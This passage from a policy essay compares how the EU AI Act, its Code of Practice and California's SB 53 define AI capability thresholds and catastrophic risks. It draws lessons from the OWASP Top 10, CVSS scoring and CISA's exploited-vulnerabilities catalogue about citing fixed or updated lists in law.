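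A scale that ends at human ability also misses some of the worst dangers, which begin where a model outdoes people, for instance by attacking thousands of networks at once. The trial version of the OECD's indicators rated problem solving at level 2, based on the technology of late 2024. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The indicators are better suited to the OECD's own purpose of helping governments think about education and work.

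### Europe's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the official text as of 27 July 2026. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (dangers on the scale of a whole society), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less capable than the law presumes.

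These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that dozens of models would soon pass the threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Developers spend more on training each year, so the threshold covers more models that are ordinary by current standards. They also find better training methods, so a dangerous model may need less computation than it used to. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, well below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient, dangerous ones.

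Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used for training, the kinds of input and output, tests of the model's capabilities, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. A model available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU counts as having a large effect on the market. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined evidence of a model's reach in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, written for the Commission's research centre.

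The annex gives no formula for combining the criteria, which leaves room for judgement. But none of the criteria refers to a specific danger, and the Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That would be difficult to show for a small model that was excellent at hacking but ordinary at everything else. The rules also cover only general-purpose models, which excludes a specialised tool for designing proteins.

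### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a separate document from the EU AI Act, names the dangers. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in the Act's systemic-risk class must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Governance Framework has the same four categories.

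For each systemic risk, the EU requires the developer to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and to say when it would find the risk unacceptable. The EU uses a numerical threshold to decide which developers need a capability profile, but lets each developer decide what the levels in that profile mean.

The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks that it doesn't name. They must compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, drawing on research, incidents, and what they know of their own and similar models. They then decide which of these are systemic. Like the catch-all clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this duty covers dangers that the official list omits. Its value depends on how well developers search, because one that finds no other risks can move on to testing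 for the four named ones. The Commission could check the search by asking signatories what they looked for and comparing their answers.

Meta declined to sign. It still has to obey the Act but can choose how to show that it does, so the Commission may have to judge Meta's models against a different list.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities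 if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The law defines catastrophic risk with a number and a list together. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This is a low bar by the standards of disaster planning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

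- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's condition about human oversight leaves a gap. If a gang used a model to shut down a group of hospitals and supervised it throughout, the attack might not count, even if many patients died. There seems to be little reason for a law about severe harm to treat this differently from help with a virus, which counts whether or not a person is in charge. The list also omits manipulation and has no general clause for unforeseen conduct. A developer that assessed only what SB 53 names would do less than the EU's Code requires.

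Like the Code, SB 53 lets each developer define its own capability thresholds. The state can punish a company for breaking its published framework, but has little say over how demanding the framework is.

### Who can change what

The European Commission can amend some parts of the AI Act itself, while others need new legislation (European Commission, 2025). It can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also adjust the criteria in Annex XIII and the list of high-risk uses of AI in Annex III, and it must review that list every year.

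| Rule | Type | Who can change it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Number | The Commission | Three months for objections, which Parliament or governments can double |
| Annex XIII criteria | Mixed | The Commission | The same |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | List | The Commission, within limits the Act sets | The same, with a yearly review |
| Named risks in the Code of Practice | List | The Commission's AI Office, through a revision with developers and experts | No fixed period |
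| SB 53 thresholds for compute and revenue | Numbers | California's legislature | Yearly advice from a state agency, starting by January 2027 |
| SB 53 definition of catastrophic risk | Number and list | California's legislature | No scheduled review |

California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the numerical definitions that decide which models and developers the state's AI law covers. It must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law applies to them. These are good reasons for using numbers in those definitions. But no agency is responsible for considering whether a new danger should be added to the list that defines catastrophic risk.

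Regulators don't always use their power to change a rule quickly. The European Commission has said that it may adjust its compute threshold or add others, but the figure in the official text was still 10²⁵ almost two years after the Act entered into force. The Commission learned from consultations in 2025 that other parts of the Act were hard to put into practice. It proposed amendments that November, and they were law by late July 2026. Ordinary legislation was faster in this case because companies and governments were pressing for the changes. Requiring the Commission to review each number by a deadline, and to publish its reasons for leaving any number unchanged, would put some of the same pressure on it.

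### When a list becomes a duty

The OWASP Top 10 became binding on businesses through the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Shops and payment companies that handle card data must follow this standard, which the big card brands enforce through contracts. Version 1.2, from 2008, required developers of web applications to prevent ten kinds of flaw taken directly from OWASP's 2007 list. If OWASP updated its guide, developers had to use the current version.

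This helped customers, because even a small shop that had never heard of SQL injection now had to protect them against it. But a list of ten headings meant to raise awareness makes a poor specification. OWASP itself calls the Top 10 a bare minimum and directs people who need a testable standard to its longer Application Security Verification Standard. A company that wanted only to pass an audit could buy a scanner that looked for the ten flaws and do nothing more.

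The link to the payment card rules also gave OWASP's own decisions larger consequences. By 2017 the rules required companies to follow current good practice and cited OWASP's guide as one example. If OWASP had kept the disputed category on attack protection that year, auditors could have started asking shops for the kind of product the category's proposer sold. A capability list would face much stronger commercial pressure once its entries could delay a model worth billions of dollars.

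The card standard gradually came to rely less on OWASP's list. Version 2.0, in 2010, named OWASP as one of several sources of good practice. Version 4.0, in 2022, has its own short list of attack types, such as injection and attacks on access control, and also covers any high-risk flaws that the company identifies through its own monitoring. The new version kept what was useful in OWASP's list, added definitions that auditors could apply, and covered what the list might miss. AI lawmakers could take the same approach, since a legal duty needs more exact wording than a public warning.

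### When a score becomes a duty

The security field has also tried scoring the entries on a list. Many CVE records carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system. An analyst answers several questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password and what the attack would damage, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

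Consider two flaws that any stranger on the internet can easily exploit. One exposes all the data on a server, and the other only crashes it. Under version 3.1, the calculation is identical for both:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5. A law firm would worry far more about the exposed data, while a hospital might worry more about the crash. FIRST requires analysts to publish their individual ratings with the score, as a line of abbreviations, but many rules depend only on the total. For example, when approved companies scan a shop's systems under the card standard, the shop normally fails if a flaw scores 4.0 or more.

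The card industry fails systems based on the scores of their security flaws, but it had to add a short list of exceptions. Flaws that can only knock a system offline don't count, because they don't expose card data. Some others, including SQL injection, cause a system to fail whatever their score.

Critics have three main complaints about the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared scores with real attacks in 2014 and concluded that fixing flaws because they had high scores was about as effective as fixing flaws chosen at random. Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2018 that nobody had justified the formula, which does arithmetic with categories such as "low" and "high" as if they were measured quantities. People also apply the ratings inconsistently. When Julia Wunder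 and colleagues asked 59 users to score the same flaws a second time, 68% of them changed their severity ratings.

FIRST answers the first complaint by saying that CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, and that users are supposed to adjust the score for current attacks and for their own systems. Most don't, partly because the basic score is free and adjusting it takes work. In version 4.0, released in 2023, FIRST gave the adjusted scores separate names so that readers can see when somebody has skipped this step. It also replaced the old formula with a ranking that experts produced by comparing groups of flaws. The ranking is a better basis for the score, but the result is still one number, and regulators can still write "7.0 or higher" into a rule despite the new names.

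In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30, based on their CVSS scores. In 2021 it added a list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, with a deadline for fixing each flaw. CISA explained that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. The catalogue directs agencies to those few, including some with modest scores.

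Waiting for a first attack before listing a security flaw works because repairing the flaw still protects everyone who hasn't been attacked. A list of dangerous AI capabilities can't wait in the same way, but each deadline should still be tied to a named danger and the evidence for it. If the list's steward publishes severity scores at all, lawmakers should use them to decide which entries to examine first.

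### Citing a fixed release or the latest one

The early payment card standard followed whichever edition of OWASP's list was the latest. A private body can require this by contract, but a legislature that did so would be letting the list's maintainer write future law. US federal regulations avoid this problem. When an agency makes an outside publication part of a rule, only the edition approved for that rule has legal force until the agency adopts a later one.

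A fixed release is fair to developers because they know exactly what they must do, and it protects them if somebody takes control of the list's steward. But it also becomes outdated. On a half-yearly schedule, a new capability takes about nine months on average to reach the list. If an agency needs three more months to adopt the release, a capability that doubles every four months will have grown eightfold by the time any duty applies to it. If the change has to wait two years for a legislature instead, the capability will have grown about 300-fold.

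The law should name a specific release of the list and give an agency the power to replace it with a later one. Each new regular release could take effect 60 days after publication unless the agency objected to a particular entry and published its reasons. This would make adoption the default, which the EU's experience with its compute threshold suggests is necessary. Developers could appeal, and the agency would remain answerable to the courts and the legislature for the entries it allowed to take effect.

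A list entry can trigger some duties sooner than others. Testing for a new capability costs little compared with withdrawing a product, so a provisional entry could require developers to test for it and report the result within a month. If the entry proved mistaken, developers would have lost only the cost of some tests. Restricting access or halting development should require a confirmed entry and a decision by the agency about the specific model.
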